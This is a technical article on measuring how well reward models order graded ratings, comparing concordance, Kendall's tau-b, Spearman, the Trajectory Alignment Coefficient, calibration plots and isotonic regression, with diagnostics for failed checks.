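| Good minus neutral | 1.1 (0.5 to 1.6) | 8/9 | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) | 9/9 |
| Good minus bad | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.4) | 9/9 | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.2) | 9/9 |

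Model B doesn't distinguish neutral items from bad ones, so a policy trained on it would get no extra reward for improving a bad answer to a neutral one. The difference in scale between the models is too small to matter here, since the standard deviations of their nine rewards are 0.97 and 1.00.

B's rewards look as if B was trained on labels that merge bad and neutral, but nine items are far too few to establish this. With three items per level, a model that ordered neutral and bad items at random would get at least 8 of the 9 neutral-bad pairs right 10% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 67 independent items per level.

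### Rank correlations and ties

Researchers often prefer a single number for the whole scale, such as Kendall's tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P counts the pairs of items that the rewards and ratings put in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. X_0 counts the pairs with equal rewards but different ratings, and Y_0 counts the pairs with equal ratings but different rewards. For Model A, P is 25, Q is 2, X_0 is 0 and Y_0 is 9, which gives a Kendall's tau-b of 0.74. Model B has a tau-b of 0.55.

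So far, the right model has the highest tau-b. We now add Model C, which gives every good item a reward of 1 and every other item 0. The table also includes Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank.

| Model | Concordance, all levels | Tau-b | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
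| C | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Model C doesn't distinguish between neutral and bad, yet it scores highest on both correlations. It does so because it gives equal rewards to items with equal ratings, whereas A scores lower because its rewards vary within each rating level. That is a strange reason for a reward model to score lower, since two good answers needn't be equally good.

The highest possible tau-b also depends on the number of rating levels. A model that orders the ratings perfectly and gives no tied rewards reaches about 0.71 on a large test with two equally common levels, 0.82 with three and 0.89 with five. Tau-b may therefore be higher on a five-level test than on a binary one only because the test has more levels.

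### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses tau-b to test reward functions for robots and games, in a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories (stretches of behaviour), and the reward function ranks the same pairs by total reward. TAC is the tau-b between the two rankings, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means every pair is reversed. The person's ranking can be incomplete. For example, if someone prefers trajectories 1 and 2 to trajectory 3 without comparing 1 with 2, and the reward function ranks 1 above 3 but 3 above 2, one pair agrees and one disagrees, so TAC is 0.

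Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves TAC unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, a common technique that adds to each step's reward the discounted change in some function of the situation, but Muslimani and colleagues prove that it preserves every ranking only if the trajectories share the same distribution of starting points. This condition is the robotics equivalent of comparing only answers to the same prompt.

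TAC usually tests order, but it can also test the size of gaps, because people can rank gambles as well as single trajectories. In one of the TAC examples, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe drive with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked agrees with the order of the three outcomes but thinks the penalty for a crash is too small. To match that preference, the reward for a crash would have to be below −90. Asking raters to choose between a neutral answer and an even gamble on a good or bad one would show which of the two reward tables in the first section is right.

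The evidence that TAC helps people design rewards comes from two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions, and with TAC they picked one that produced a good policy 41% more often. In the second, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Landers trained with the resulting rewards reached the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen TAC scores and 20% otherwise. This second result is suggestive at best, because the groups had six and five people and the one-sided p-value was 0.042.

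The second paper also turns TAC into a training loss, Soft-TAC, which scores each pair with tanh(αΔ), where Δ is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's and α sets the steepness. Muslimani and colleagues prove that for very large α, label errors don't change the best solution if each pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong. But this robustness also means that the loss ignores how often people agree. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it has no finite best value of Δ. If 80% of people prefer A, the average Soft-TAC score is 0.6·tanh(αΔ), which keeps rising as Δ grows, as it would with 60% or 99% agreement.

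Kharyal and colleagues used TAC to compare the rewards learned by R4 and competing methods with the simulator's built-in reward. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which appear in the table, learn from pairwise preferences.

| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: final return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 |
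| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 |

On Walker, the five methods rank in the same order by TAC as by final return. On Cheetah, the order of the top four is reversed. R4 also had the highest TAC on the third task, Humanoid, with 0.63 against 0.35 for the next best.

The Cheetah result may be due more to the test than to the rewards. Kharyal and colleagues calculated TAC on trajectories from training, which differ between methods. A robot that soon runs well produces many similar fast clips, which are harder to rank than a mixture of stumbling and running. Scoring all five reward models on the same set of clips would remove this problem.

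### Average rewards and calibration plots

The appendix of *Llama 2* describes an early check against graded ratings. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate each answer on a seven-point scale, then plotted the average reward against the rating, with a band of one standard deviation on either side. The average reward rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety, and they concluded that their reward models were well calibrated overall.

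A rising average is a weak test, though. Suppose the average reward, across the seven levels, rises by 0.2 standard deviations at each step. The model would correctly order only 56% of pairs from neighbouring levels and 80% of pairs from the top and bottom levels.

Average scores for each rating group do reveal gross failures. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared two language models with human reviewers of manuscripts. The human averages were 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. When the models read the text without figures, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A test that used only clear accepts would have made the models look close to human reviewers. These models write their scores as text and are not trained reward models, but the same check applies to reward models.

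Calibration concerns probabilities, so to test it on pairs, one groups them by reward difference and plots how often raters preferred the higher-scoring item. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should prefer that item in 88% of pairs with a difference of 2. If they prefer it in only 70%, the difference should have been 0.85, and the model's value is 2.4 times what it should be. Concordance can't reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

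But a well-calibrated model can still fail to separate levels. A model that gives every answer the same reward predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the answers appear in random order. Plots of average rating against reward can also hide ordering errors. If we code bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2, sort Model B's nine items by reward and divide them into thirds, the average ratings are 0.33, 0.67 and 2. The plot rises at every step, even though B orders fewer than half of the neutral–bad pairs correctly.

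### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing sequence closest to a given sequence in squared distance. The standard algorithm looks for adjacent values in the wrong order and replaces both with their average. Model A's average rewards for bad, neutral and good are −0.50, 0.33 and 1.33, so nothing changes. Model B's are −0.60, −0.63 and 1.30, so the algorithm merges the first two into −0.62. A merge indicates that the model ranks those levels in the wrong order, although a reversal of 0.03 could easily be chance. Resampling the prompts and repeating the regression shows how often the same two levels merge.

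Isotonic regression can also convert rewards into expected ratings, but it can't correct the reward model's ordering. It fits a never-decreasing function of the reward, which either keeps two items in their current order or gives them equal expected ratings, so correcting the order requires training the model differently.

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to training labels instead. A teacher model, GPT-5-mini, scored videos of robots from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the scores contradicted the comparison. The team trusts the comparisons and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. In their example, four videos that the comparisons rank from worst to best have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The algorithm replaces the 3 and the 2 with 2.5, and rounding up gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

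Editing reduces the share of contradictions in the training labels to 0%, but only because ties don't count as contradictions. In the example, the third video gets the same score as the second, even though it won their direct comparison. Giving every video a 3 would also reduce the share to 0%, so this figure isn't evidence that the scores separate better videos from worse ones.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the edited scores, before rounding, are at least as close to the true scores as the originals if the comparisons agree with the true order. If a comparison is wrong, editing can make correct scores worse.

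On new videos, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's scores and comparisons agreed 71.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the same model trained on the unedited labels. The first training stage, which left out the scores that needed editing, raised consistency to 67.1%. The second stage, reinforcement learning on the edited scores, raised it to 71.9%. The team didn't run the second stage on the unedited versions of the same scores, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the edits.

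A model can also be consistent but wrong, because it can make the same mistake in its scores and its comparisons. On 1,000 test items with human ratings, the Spearman correlation with human judgement was 0.42 for the model's scores and 0.55 for its comparisons. RoboReward, an earlier model trained only on scores, reached 0.38 and 0.49.

### Which measures predict a better policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether measures on held-out data predict the quality of the trained policy. They trained nine versions of the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot with direct preference optimisation, each using a different reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between these versions and a few untrained baselines.

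Pairwise accuracy, the share of human comparisons that a reward model gets right, was the best predictor. Spearman and Kendall correlations predicted almost nothing, but they compared rankings of the 20 chatbots that had written the test answers, not rankings of the answers. A reward model can rank chatbots well by averaging over many answers while misjudging a large share of them. The result is therefore weak evidence against using rank correlations between individual answers.

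Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompts (coding or maths, for instance) predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. By the same reasoning, the lowest concordance between neighbouring levels is probably more informative than the average over the scale. This inference is tentative because, with nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest result from many combinations.

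The study can't show whether the size of reward gaps matters. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues took the highest-scoring of 16 answers as the winner and chose the loser by drawing a rank at random, so the chatbots learned only from the order of the rewards. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning on the rewards themselves may require different qualities in a reward model.

They also tested how well reward models pick from up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. On a coding benchmark, many models' picks got worse as the number of answers grew. Concordance can miss this failure. Suppose 16 of the 32 answers are correct, and the model ranks one wrong answer first but every correct answer above the other 15 wrong ones. Its concordance is 94%, even though it picks a wrong answer. It therefore helps to read the highest-scoring items as well as calculate the concordance.

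### Finding out why a check failed

If the concordance between neutral and bad is only 70%, the training labels may have had too few levels, the ratings may be noisy, the model may be too weak, or "bad" may cover several different faults. These causes need different remedies, and one can't tell them apart from the concordance alone.

Noise in the held-out ratings is the easiest cause to test. If a fifth of the neutral and bad labels are swapped, a model that orders 95% of the pairs correctly will appear to order only 77% correctly. To check for this, one can collect more ratings of each item, regroup the items by their average rating and recalculate the concordance. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward models with the average of 25 human ratings per answer, which removes most random error. If the concordance stays at 70% with averages like these, something other than rating noise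 is the cause.

The next step is to ask raters what was wrong with each bad answer. Suppose half of the bad answers are rude and half contain factual errors. A model that ranks neutral answers above 95% of the rude ones but only 45% of the inaccurate ones has an overall concordance of 70%. If separate reward models for politeness and accuracy both work, the problem was combining the two on one scale. If the accuracy model also fails, the underlying language model probably can't judge accuracy well enough.

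One can test for too few levels by training the same model on the same items twice, once with all the levels and once with bad and neutral merged. Both runs should use the threshold model so that the loss has the same form, and each needs several repetitions to rule out chance differences between runs. The table shows the expected effect of each test on the concordance between neutral and bad.

| Cause | More ratings per held-out item | Bad items split by fault | All levels in training |
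|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy held-out ratings | Rises | Low for every fault | Little change |
| Several qualities on one scale | Little change | High for some faults, low for others | Little change |
| Too few levels in training | Little change | Usually low for every fault | Rises |
| Weak model or noisy training ratings | Little change | Usually low for every fault | Little change |

The last row still combines two causes. One can separate them by collecting many ratings for each of a set of neutral and bad answers, then training the model only to distinguish the two levels. If it succeeds on new answers, it can represent the distinction, and either the original training ratings were too noisy or the loss function was poorly suited to them. If it fails, one can train a larger model on the same answers. An improvement means the first model was too weak, while a second failure suggests there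 are too few examples.
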